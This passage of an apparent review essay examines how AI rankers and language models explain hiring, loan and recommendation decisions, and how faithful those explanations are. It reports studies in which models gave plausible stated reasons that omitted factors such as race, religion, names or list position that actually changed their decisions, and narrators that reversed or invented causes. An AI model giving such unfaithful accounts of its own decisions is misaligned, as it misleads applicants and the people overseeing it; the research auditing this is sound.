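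Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Beyond Polarization*. They first confirmed the gap in models of up to 32 billion parameters, then tested three fixes in models of up to 14 billion: rewarding correct verdicts, adding five-level relevance labels, and giving the finished reasoning to a separate scorer. Each fix improved the reasoning rankers in most tests, but none closed the gap with the rankers that don't reason, which got the same help where they needed it. They also trained one model to write its verdict both before and after its reasoning. The two verdicts used identical words, but sorting candidates by the probability the model gave the first verdict produced an NDCG of 72.7, compared with 68.2 for the second.

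Chen and colleagues suggest that putting a judgment into words loses fine distinctions. This is plausible, but the loss isn't inevitable, because the model still has access to the original passage after it has reasoned. Training may instead lead it to rely too heavily on its own conclusion.

These experiments judged passages one at a time. Reasoning seems more useful when a model reads the whole list and does not have to state its verdict in words. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) scores each passage by attention, which here measures how much the model draws on the passage while processing the question. Its 3-billion-parameter ranker, trained without written reasoning, beat the 32-billion-parameter reasoning ranker ReasonRank on average on the harder searches.

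*RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) adds reasoning to this method. One model reads all the passages and writes a reasoning text, and a second model measures the attention from this text to each passage. Across nine sets of questions, the average NDCG was 82.2, compared with 80.3 using the question's own words instead of the reasoning text and 78.3 for ReasonRank. Part of the gain may come from using two models instead of one.

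Reasoning that helps a ranker in this way may be useless to a recruiter. Yan and colleagues trained the reasoning text only to improve the order, and they warn that people may not be able to read it. *QReason* (2026) reasons about the query before the ranking starts, which improved several models' results. In hiring, this would mean working out once what the job requires. The same text would then apply to all 290 applicants, so it could not explain why one of them came third.

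Written reasoning can also make judgments more stable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, models were generally less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation. So turning explanations off could improve a ranking built from probabilities but make direct comparisons less reliable.

### Requiring a rationale for every résumé

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models would judge résumés more fairly if they had to justify their judgments. They wrote one résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested a gender and an ethnicity without affecting the stated qualifications. The models judged the résumés twice, once giving only a verdict or score and once first writing two or three sentences to explain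 their judgment.

In comparisons with the original résumé, the gap between the win rates of the most and least favored groups averaged 6.5 percentage points without a rationale and 7.2 with one. When the models scored résumés separately, the gap in how often groups got the top score rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points with a rationale. The gap narrowed for some models and widened for others, and no test for a consistent direction was statistically significant. The slight increase may be chance, but the results give an employer no reason to expect a rationale to reduce bias.

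The models also gave equally qualified applicants different scores more often when they wrote a rationale. If the added details had not affected the scores, every version would have tied for the top score in every job. On average, a group reached the top score in about 30% of jobs without a rationale and 24% with one. Writing two or three sentences about each applicant may make a model focus more on hobbies and activities, the only things that differed, but Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

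In a search experiment on Wikipedia articles, reasoning made no difference to how much exposure different groups received. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) compared three rankers that reason with three that do not. Its measure compares each group's share of attention near the top of the results with a target share, and 1 is a perfect match. Every ranker scored between 0.33 and 0.35, about the same as the list it started from. The rankers had different training and underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning as cleanly as turning reasoning on and off in the same model would.

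## How the text of a reason is written and checked

A ranker produces scores or an order, not the sentences a recruiter reads. Software can write those sentences by filling in a template, having a language model describe computed attributions, quoting the applicant's documents, or having a model write freely in the style of past explanations. Each method uses different information, so each can produce different errors.

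### One set of scores, three narrations

Candidate C missed the employer's shortlist by one place. C's score of 0.69 differs from the pool average for these reasons:

| Criterion | C | Pool average | Effect on C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 0.8 | 0.725 | +0.038 |
| Experience | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.060 |
| Availability | 0.7 | 0.625 | +0.015 |

A language model that receives this table might write any of these texts:

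| Narration | Text |
|---|---|
| Accurate | "Limited experience held this candidate back most. Good skills and, to a lesser degree, early availability helped." |
| Reordered | "Early availability was this candidate's main strength, followed by good skills. Limited experience counted slightly against the candidate." |
| Added cause | "Limited experience, due to a career break, held this candidate back most. Good skills and, to a lesser degree, early availability helped." |

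The reordered text presents the smallest effect as C's main strength and understates the largest. A recruiter who compared the text with C's CV would find nothing wrong, because C is available early and has good skills. But C might conclude from the text that gaining experience would hardly help.

The added cause is a different kind of error. C's CV may show a career break, but the table doesn't include one and the formula has no term for breaks. C could reasonably suspect that the employer penalizes people for taking time out.

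### Filling in a template

A template is fixed text with gaps, such as "Main strength: ___. Main weakness: ___." A program fills the gaps with the criteria that had the largest positive and negative effects, which for C are skills and experience. Early recommender systems mostly worked this way, according to *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025). Their text stayed close to the model's logic but could not express anything subtle.

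This template can't add a career break because it has no slot for one. It can still mislead by omission. For D, it would name availability as the main strength (+0.035) but omit experience, which helped almost as much (+0.030). The fixed words can also be wrong. "A strong match on ___" is false for an applicant whose best criterion is still weak.

Templates also repeat any error in the numbers they receive, such as years of experience that the software misread from a CV.

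### Narrating computed attributions

Lenders often use opaque models and may have to tell applicants why they refused a loan, so they are interested in narrators like JobMatchAI's, which turn computed numbers into prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of this method in credit risk, warns that fluent writing can make an unsupported reason more persuasive than the correct one.

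Language models can copy a list of attributions almost perfectly. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, trained two models to predict loan defaults from 24 features. They gave three language models the features in order of importance for 500 loans and told them to return the same list. The only error in 3,000 outputs was a feature name in which "Past 2 Years" became "Past 2 Months". But the language models returned only lists of names, not sentences, and didn't have to state whether a feature had helped or hurt the borrower.

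Prose leads to more errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared free-text narrations with the SHAP attributions behind them, checking each feature's value, direction and rank. Every language model stated at least 90% of the values correctly on every dataset. The models got direction wrong more often, especially in a set of German credit records where some facts that sound bad, such as having no checking account, had raised the applicant's score. In 86% of all errors of direction, the narration presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In most errors of rank, as in the reordered text about C, the narration gave the right top three features in the wrong order.

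The paper identifies two causes of these errors. Sometimes the model's explanation reflects general assumptions about credit instead of the attributions. In the German data, for example, GPT-4o mini listed checking-account status first regardless of its SHAP rank. Other times the explanation misstates the facts in a way that supports the refusal. These errors can affect some groups more than others because the feature values that trigger them are more common in those groups.

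*How good is my story?* (2024) tested narrators on manipulated attribution tables. In data on student grades, the narrators departed from the table most often on the number of classes a student had failed. This fits the idea that language models correct statements that seem unreasonable, such as a claim that past failures raised a student's predicted grade.

In hiring, such a correction could hide a fault in the ranker. If the employer's learned experience curve falls for very experienced people, an accurate narration would include the statement that long experience lowered an applicant's score. A narrator that "corrects" this statement would remove the sentence that might have led someone to fix the curve.

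Software can catch many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the rank, direction and value that a finished narration gives for each feature. A program compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches, and another language model turns the list into feedback for correcting the text. This check should catch the reordered text about C, but it could miss the career break because the table has no row for it.

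A narration that passes this check matches the attributions, but the attributions may themselves describe the ranker poorly.

### Explaining without the attributions

Geng and colleagues also tested what happens when the writer has only the case and the result. The language models received a borrower's details and the predicted chance of default, and had to name the four features that had mattered most. In some tests, they first saw two worked examples. These are the average shares of the four features that matched the reference, which was the regression's own terms for one credit model and SHAP values for the other:

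| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Decision trees, no examples | Decision trees, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would match 17% on average. Without examples, no language model did much better than that, and some did worse. Geng and colleagues think the language models' answers reflected general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. Newer models might score higher, but their answers would still be guesses without some information about how the credit model worked.

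A chatbot given only a CV and its score will probably explain the score by listing things that recruiters usually care about, whether or not they affected it.

### Quoting the applicant's documents

Quotations are easier to check than paraphrases. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) gives the example of a moderation system that removes a comment for containing a personal attack. If the system quotes the comment, a reader can see that the removal was a mistake, because the comment praises a restaurant's barbecue and uses an offensive word for emphasis. A written explanation that the comment uses the word as an attack would sound reasonable.

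One study asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to answer questions about documents and quote the supporting passages. A program then searched each document for the exact words quoted. On three of the five datasets, fewer than 5% of responses contained no valid quotation. On long scientific articles, the rate was 40% for a faster version of GPT-4 and 25% for Gemini. An employer can run the same search on every quotation in a shortlist at almost no cost.

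An exact quotation can still mislead. If a CV reads "I assisted the manager who led a team of twelve", the words "led a team of twelve" will pass the search but wrongly suggest that the candidate led the team. Readers therefore have to see the full sentence as well.

Poor quotations can be a sign of a wrong answer. Elbakian and Carton compared the models' quotations with passages that people had marked as evidence, using F1, the same score as in the VERDICT tests. GPT-4's quotations scored 0.76 when it judged scientific claims correctly and 0.11 when it was wrong. But on health questions the scores were 0.37 and 0.29, too close for the quotations to help much in spotting errors.

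Elbakian and Carton note that these results don't show that the quoted passage determined the answer, because the model generates the quotation alongside its answer. Documents also often contain more than one passage that supports the same conclusion. In 150 cases on health questions, GPT-4's quotations missed much of the evidence people had marked. In 103 of them, the model could still answer correctly after the researchers removed the marked evidence from the document. Likewise, if a CV mentions SQL in three places, quoting one of them shows that the applicant has used SQL but not that the quoted sentence affected the ranking.

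### Free text learned from reviews

Many recommender systems learn to write explanations from customer reviews. Such a system takes the user and the product, usually represented as lists of numbers, and predicts what the user might write about the product. Sani and colleagues object that a review gives a customer's opinion after a purchase, while an explanation should give the system's reasons for the recommendation.

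The generated text can be very generic. In one example, a hotel guest had praised the boat into town, but all six of the older systems tested wrote about the pool. For one of these systems, ERRA, only 5% of the sentences about hotels were unique.

*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, December 2025) measures how often explanations written by recommendation models agree with what the customer wrote. The study used Amazon reviews in five product categories. A language model, Llama 3 8B, split each review into short statements, each about one feature, and labeled them positive, negative or neutral. From a sweater review, for example, it extracted that the design is cute, the material feels cheap and the size is accurate. It left out that the sweater was a gift, because that doesn't explain the customer's opinion. A program then joined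 the statements into a reference explanation with stock phrases such as "The user would appreciate this product because".

Six recommender systems wrote explanations without seeing the review. A language model then judged whether the reference explanation supported each generated statement. Precision is the share of generated statements that the reference supports, and recall is the share of reference statements that the generated explanation covers. For example, a system might say that the sweater has a cute design, soft material and a tight fit. The reference supports one of these three statements, and the explanation covers one of the three reference statements, so precision and recall are both 33%.

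These are the ranges across the five product categories:

| Recommender | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| XRec | 23–33% | 19–30% |
| Att2Seq | 23–28% | 19–24% |
| CER | 19–26% | 12–17% |
| PEPLER | 16–26% | 12–21% |
| PETER | 18–24% | 12–15% |
| NRT | 4–21% | 0.3–10% |

XRec had the highest precision, 32.88% on sports goods, and NRT had the lowest, 4.38% on toys. Yet the same six systems scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity where 1 is a perfect match.

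BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. "Soft material" and "cheap material" therefore get a high score, although they would lead a buyer to opposite conclusions. Stock phrases in the references probably raise scores further, because a system trained on these references learns to repeat those phrases. Sani and colleagues show that the score depends little on whether a sentence makes sense. They compared a sentence about loving a hotel's spacious rooms and beautiful view with the scrambled version "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I", and the pair scored 0.94.

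Kabongo and Guigue repeated the check with a different method, using a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Support was low again, and some systems' statements contradicted the reference more than they agreed with it. But the two methods ranked the systems differently. XRec had the highest precision in four of the five categories by the first method and the lowest in those four by the second. An employer could use such a check to detect widespread errors, but one checker isn't a reliable basis for choosing between two vendors.

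### What carries over from shopping to hiring

We can't infer from these low percentages that two-thirds of the reasons on a hiring shortlist are false, because the recommenders had to predict a review they hadn't seen, whereas a model writing about an applicant usually has the CV. A statement also counted as unsupported if it was true of the product but the customer hadn't mentioned it. Five of the six systems didn't use a large language model of the current kind, and the sixth, XRec, used Llama 2, which is now very old.

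The problem with similarity scores does apply here. "Has five years of experience with SQL" and "Has no experience with SQL" share most of their words but contradict each other. If a vendor reports that its explanations score 0.9 for similarity to those of expert recruiters, the employer still doesn't know how many of the statements are true.

Splitting an explanation into statements and checking each one also works for CVs and medical records, and is easier there because the document is available before the model writes the explanation. A reviewer can look for a passage in the CV that supports "five years of experience" and reject the statement if there is none.

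A model trained on past explanations may also learn to repeat unhelpful ones. If an employer trained a model on old rejection letters, it would learn what recruiters used to tell applicants. The most common sentence in those letters may be "We had stronger candidates", which gives nobody a usable reason.

### Whether reasons stay stable when the input is noisy

Real records contain accidental clicks, missing dates and entries in the wrong order. *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such noise changes explanations. The researchers created 100 artificial shoppers and used 20 of them in the test, each with a recommended product. Four language models explained each recommendation from the original shopping history and again from altered versions. The researchers altered the histories by adding random purchases, shuffling the order, mixing in purchases from categories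 the shopper rarely used, shifting the shopper's interests or deleting details, each at five levels of severity.

The researchers compared each pair of explanations on vocabulary, keywords, phrasing and length, and combined the results into a score where 1 means no change. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.53, and the two smallest averaged 0.49. In one example, the explanation for a skincare recommendation first cited an interest in beauty products. After they added sports purchases to the history, it also cited an "active lifestyle", although the recommended product was the same.

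The scores are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't report how similar two explanations of the same unaltered history are. Language models often word the same answer differently each time. The average score fell only from 0.533 with the mildest changes to 0.524 with the most severe, so much of the difference between explanations may be ordinary variation in wording.

The test also kept the product fixed and included no ranker that could have responded to the noise, so the researchers could not tell whether the explanation should have changed. If added experience moves an applicant from tenth place to third, a good explanation should change too, but a system that printed the same sentence for everyone would get a perfect score for stability. A more useful test for a shortlist would rerun the ranker and the writer together after a trivial edit, such as reformatting the CV. If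 the applicant's place and the factors behind it stay the same but the main stated reason changes, at least one of the two explanations misstates what mattered most.

### FIRE: writing from the recommender's own features

Sani and colleagues designed FIRE to give reasons taken from the recommender instead of imitating reviews. A language model first extracts users' needs and products' features from past reviews, and a program groups similar phrases under headings such as "reliable service". For each heading, the recommender receives the number of mentions and the sum of the ratings in the reviews that mention it. It then uses decision trees to predict whether the user will like, dislike or be neutral about the product. SHAP identifies the features with the largest effects on the prediction, and a language model writes 20 to 30 words about up to five of them.

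FIRE predicted users' opinions about as well as the older systems, so using readable features caused little or no loss of accuracy here. But its evaluation doesn't establish that the text is faithful. One test checked whether the tone matched the predicted opinion, which the prompt had given to the writer. Another checked whether the text linked a user's need to a product feature, which the prompt required. A third compared the needs and features in the text with those in the customer's real review. FIRE matched 56% of needs and 24% of features for hotels, more than any of the older systems, but a review is evidence of the customer's reasons, so a match doesn't show that the text gives the recommender's reasons.

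Sani and colleagues did not test whether changing a feature named in the text would change the recommender's prediction. Their design makes faithful text more likely, because the writer starts from influential features. However, they describe a prompt that lists the features' names and the predicted opinion, without the direction of each feature's effect. A writer without the directions could present a feature that counted against a hotel as a reason to recommend it. The credit narrators made the reverse mistake. A reader would also be unlikely to guess that "reliable service" stands for a count of reviews and a sum of ratings.

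### RecPIE: making the explanation part of the recommender

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, feed the explanation into the prediction. Their system, RecPIE, predicts how a Google Maps user will rate a place. A language model reads the user's past visits and writes one reason why the user might like the place and one why they might not. Another model converts both texts into numbers, and the recommender uses these with its other data to predict a rating. The language model's reward in training is

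reward = 1 / (1 + |predicted rating − actual rating|)

If the user gives five stars, a prediction of 4 scores 0.5 and a prediction of 4.8 scores 0.83. Training alternates between the language model, which learns to write texts that help the recommender, and the recommender, which learns to use them. RecPIE's prediction error was about 3% lower than that of the best of 21 other systems.

RecPIE's text can therefore affect the ranking, unlike a narration written afterwards. But the recommender may not use the text the way a reader would understand it, so the researchers also tested faithfulness. They kept the explanation fixed and reran the recommender, first without a past visit that the explanation named, then without a randomly chosen visit that it didn't name. On average, deleting a named visit changed the predicted rating 1.71 times as much as deleting an unnamed one. The ratio was 1.49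 for TallRec, a recommender built on a language model, and 1.04 for PETER, one of the systems in the Amazon study.

This is evidence that the explanations tend to name visits that matter. It doesn't show that they name the most important visit in any particular case, because the comparison was with a random unnamed visit, not the most influential one. The test also covers only which places the text names. If the explanation is that a user likes cafés with a community atmosphere, deleting one café visit doesn't show whether the atmosphere mattered.

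In another test, the researchers replaced one past visit and had the system write a new explanation. Larger changes in the text went with larger changes in the predicted rating (correlation 0.80). Some correlation is expected because RecPIE uses the text to make the prediction. TallRec did equally well. Wang and colleagues say that a faithful explanation must pass their tests, but they don't claim that passing guarantees faithfulness.

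The RecPIE evaluation also included 566 people who chose the most informative of five explanations, and 61.5% of the choices went to RecPIE. The participants were imagining someone else's travel history and couldn't see how the recommender worked, so they were judging how plausible the explanations were.

A hiring system built like RecPIE could give reasons that are faithful but ungrounded, meaning that they did affect the score but the CV doesn't establish them. RecPIE's explanations sometimes infer character traits, such as a "curiosity to explore new and offbeat destinations". A hiring system might similarly infer from three short jobs that an applicant is restless, and lower their score because of it.

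### Checking the document and rerunning the ranker

A reader can check whether a reason is grounded by comparing it with the documents, but checking whether it is faithful requires rerunning the ranker, unless the ranker is a formula with visible weights. The text that attributed C's limited experience to a career break is an example. A reader can check C's CV for the break, but to find out whether the break affected the ranking, someone has to remove it from the CV, leave everything else the same and score C again.

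Under the employer's formula, C's score would be 0.69 with or without the break, as long as the experience value stayed at 0.5, so the break was not a driver. Experience was a driver, because raising its value to the pool average of 0.7 would lift the score to 0.75 and put C first.

A language model may score the same CV differently each time, so a tester has to run the original and the edited CV repeatedly and compare their average scores. The tester also needs access to the ranker with the same settings and, if the ranker judges applicants together, the same list of competitors. A recruiter can see C's CV but often can't submit an edited copy, and C has no access to the ranker.

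## Factors that moved decisions but went unmentioned

The faulty narration of C's rejection named a career break that had no effect on C's score. Leaving out a factor that did affect the score is an error that is harder to notice. If C's name lowered the score but the only stated reason is limited experience, a reader will check the CV, find that the experience is limited and stop looking. Reading the explanation carefully won't reveal the omission, because every statement in it is true.

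### The omission test

A tester makes two versions of each application in a set, identical except for one factor. The tester runs both versions through the model and counts how many decisions change, and in which direction. The tester then reads the reasons given for the changed decisions and checks whether the factor appears in them.

Suppose an employer tests whether fluent Spanish affects a model's decisions on 1,000 CVs, for a job that doesn't require it:

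| | Interview without Spanish | Reject without Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with Spanish | 420 | 52 |
| Reject with Spanish | 28 | 500 |

With Spanish, 472 applicants get interviews, compared with 448 without it, a difference of 2.4 percentage points. The 920 CVs that got the same decision twice give no evidence of an influence. The other 80 might reflect chance variation between runs. But chance should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the split is from even:

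χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (52 − 28)² / (52 + 28) = 7.2

Here b and c are the two counts of changed decisions. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests and a value above 7.2 in less than 1%. An employer who tested 80 factors at the 5% level would expect about four false alarms, so a common correction divides the 5% by 80. A factor then needs a value of about 12 to be statistically significant, and Spanish would not reach that threshold.

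If a factor passes, the tester checks how often the reasons cite it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) treats a factor as unmentioned if the reasons cite it in at most 30% of the changed pairs. If the reason for either version cites Spanish in six of the 80 pairs, the rate is 7.5%, so Spanish counts as unmentioned.

The test can detect an influence across the group but can't show which applicants it affected. If the 28 changes against Spanish happened by chance, about 28 of the 52 changes in its favor probably did too, leaving about 24 applicants for whom Spanish made the difference. Chance changes also lower the rate at which the reasons cite Spanish, because a reason shouldn't cite Spanish when something else changed the decision.

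### The same CVs with company details added

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found such instructions effective, and with a short, simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were indeed close to zero.

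The gaps grew when the researchers added details a real employer might include. After they gave the models Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking commercial models to reason first removed the measurable gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points.

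All the gaps favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused them, but deleting it left gaps of similar size. When they removed names from the résumés and added a line about a college alumni network, the models still favored candidates in the networks of historically Black colleges over those in Georgetown's and Emory's. An employer could have tested a model with a simple prompt and a list of names, judged it fair, and then deployed it with a prompt that made it unfair.

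A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no written justification that mentioned race or gender, even where the gap was statistically significant. The researchers then examined Claude Sonnet 4's built-in reasoning in a setting where the model chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name and pronouns, but none of the reasoning acknowledged either.

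One of these résumés described about 20 years of technical work, mostly in government and the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it counted the same background against the candidate and recommended rejection. Both explanations are plausible, and a recruiter would normally see only one.

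### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the influence itself. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. They ran a separate set of synthetic prompts through the model and averaged the activations for prompts about white people and for prompts about Black people. They then rescaled the difference between the two averages to get a direction in the activations that tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

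They then moved every activation to the midpoint along each direction while the model read the résumés. For one direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v is the list of activations, u is the direction with a length of 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose one group averages 4 along the race direction and the other averages 2, so b is 3. A résumé at 3.6 moves to 3, and so does one at 2.1. The edit leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

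In four models with downloadable weights, the edit usually cut the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked on the college affiliations, although the researchers had derived the directions from other prompts. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

The edit can also change how many people get interviews. With the company details included, it raised Gemma 3 12B's average acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral's from 39.7% to 32.9%. An employer who applied the edit would have to reset the cutoff. Most employers who rent a commercial model can't apply it, because they have no access to the activations.

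The edit can make the reasons more faithful without rewriting them, because a reason that leaves out race describes a decision more accurately when race no longer affects that decision.

### Searching for factors nobody thought to vary

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for factors less obvious than race and gender. A language model reads 30 applications without seeing any decisions and suggests factors that might sway a biased reader. For each factor, a second model writes two versions of each application that differ in that factor, and a third discards factors whose edits change too much else. The target model then judges about 200 pairs, and the number of applications doubles at each stage. Along the way, the software drops factors that appear too often in the target model's stated reasons and factors that are unlikely to reach statistical significance.

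The researchers ran the search on seven models, using 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. It reported 52 unmentioned drivers, which changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Some of the 52 are different ways of signaling the same thing, such as changing a pronoun or a first name. These are a few of them:

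| Task | Model | Change to the application | Effect on acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish added | +4.0 |
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Black-sounding name | +3.7 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority instead of majority ethnicity | +6.0 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority instead of majority religion | +3.7 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Flawless English instead of frequent errors | +4.8 |
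| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Woman instead of man | +6.0 |

In the religion test, the two versions of a loan application differed by one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. In the published example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, saying the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. It approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It did not give religion as a reason for either decision. Across all decisions that changed between versions, the stated reasons included religion 12.4% of the time.

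That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the decision in it may have changed by chance. The published effect and its p-value imply that decisions changed for about 350 of the 2,500 applications, roughly 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against it. Most of those changes could be chance, so the reasons may have cited religion much more often than 12.4% of the time in the cases where it actually changed the decision.

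The result for ethnicity is stronger. The same calculation gives about 120 changes in favor of the minority applicant and 30 against, out of 1,490, and ethnicity appeared in the reasons for only 1.7% of them. In one pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described the janitor as Caucasian, the model's reasons included an implausible income for the job and possible fraud. The model approved the loan when the application described the janitor as African American, and its reasons included a strong income.

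### Many factors did appear in the reasons

Most of the factors that the software tested never reached the list of unmentioned drivers, usually because the model cited them. For Claude Sonnet 4, the factors divided as follows:

| Outcome | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited too often in reasons for the original applications | 19 | 68 | 63 |
| Cited too often when decisions changed | 46 | 59 | 8 |
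| No significant effect | 19 | 22 | 7 |
| Unmentioned driver | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 90 | 152 | 79 |

The software dropped the factors in the first row before measuring their effects, so the table doesn't show that all the cited factors were drivers. But some had large effects. In hiring, living in the right city raised the interview rate by 20 points, and a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18. These factors appeared in the reasons for every changed decision. The largest effect among the unmentioned drivers was 6 points, so the models' reasons seem to have been more likely to include the factors that mattered most.

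An employer can't assume that a model that cites a factor in one task will cite it in another. Good English influenced three models' loan decisions but went unmentioned in their reasons. In a follow-up test on hiring, it raised the interview rate by 21.5 points and appeared in the reasons 79% of the time.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its reasons for the original résumés, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But some of its loan decisions mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. The researchers' definition counts this as a citation, which takes the factor off the list of unmentioned factors. If the background did affect the decision, calling it irrelevant is more misleading than not mentioning it.

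### Measuring how far reasons and effects agree

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares how much each factor affected a model's answers with how often the explanations implied that it did, whereas the omission test sorts factors into mentioned and unmentioned. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, repeating the question 100 times. It chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man 74% of the time. After they swapped the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited skills, personality and age but never gender.

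To measure a factor's effect, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If pₖ is the original probability of answer k and qₖ is its probability after the change, then

effect = Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

For the nurses, this gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The second number is the share of explanations implying that the factor mattered, which is 0% for gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the factors in a question. A score of 1 means the explanations cite factors in proportion to their effects.

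Two of the tested questions show how the numbers can diverge. One asked which of two men helping at a bake sale was incompetent, and the other asked how to treat a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice:

| Question and model | Factor | Effect | Explanations implying it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake sale, GPT-4o | Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |
| Bake sale, GPT-4o | What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
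| Treatment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Treatment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

GPT-4o almost always replied that it could not tell which man was incompetent, because their actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers deleted the information about wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, so ambiguity alone did not stop it from choosing. Matton and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judging people by social group. Even if the model was being cautious rather than prejudiced, its explanation was unfaithful because it left out the effect of the wealth information.

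The treatment question is closer to trial matching. A patient's mental state is a legitimate consideration, so leaving it out of the explanation doesn't hide discrimination. But a doctor checking the recommendation would look at the vital signs, which affected it much less than the mental state did.

On 30 questions about social groups, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models. GPT-4o's 0.56, for example, could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 0.86. The questions about social groups came from a set that other researchers had designed to make hidden bias more likely, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

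A model can also score well when its explanations leave out an important factor. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question because its explanations always cited the men's actions, which had the largest effect. Wealth had the second-largest effect, 0.28, but only 2% of the explanations implied that it mattered.

### A low-stakes case with hotels

Hotel recommendations are low-stakes, but hotel features are easy to randomize. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) had 12 models choose among five invented hotels more than 60,000 times. The study randomly varied each hotel's rating, price, reviews, other features and position in the list. Each model named its choice and then gave a reason in one or two sentences.

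A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points. Being listed last instead of first lowered the chance by 3.7 points. On average, being first had the same effect as cutting the price by about $12 a night.

The researchers then compared each feature's effect with how often it appeared in the reasons. The rank correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 depending on the model, so the reasons roughly reflected what mattered. They were less reliable on particular features. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4% of the total importance but rarely appeared in the reasons. Chain membership accounted for only 2.0%, yet it appeared in as many as 55% of one model's reasons. List position accounted for 4.1% and appeared in at most 0.7% of reasons.

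The average effect of list position overstates how much most models' reasons left out. Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points, which accounts for more than half of the average effect across the 12 models. Most of the others hardly responded to position, so their reasons did not need to mention it. A fair comparison would check each model's reasons against that model's own position effect. Baig and Ali have ties to a travel company, which supplied the computing for the audit.

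### How a name can work through true sentences

An unmentioned factor might settle the decision before the model writes anything, leaving the reasoning to cover it up. It might also influence the reasoning as the model writes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for the second effect in Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. They used the prompts from Karvonen and Marks and chose eight résumés on which the model's answer varied from run to run.

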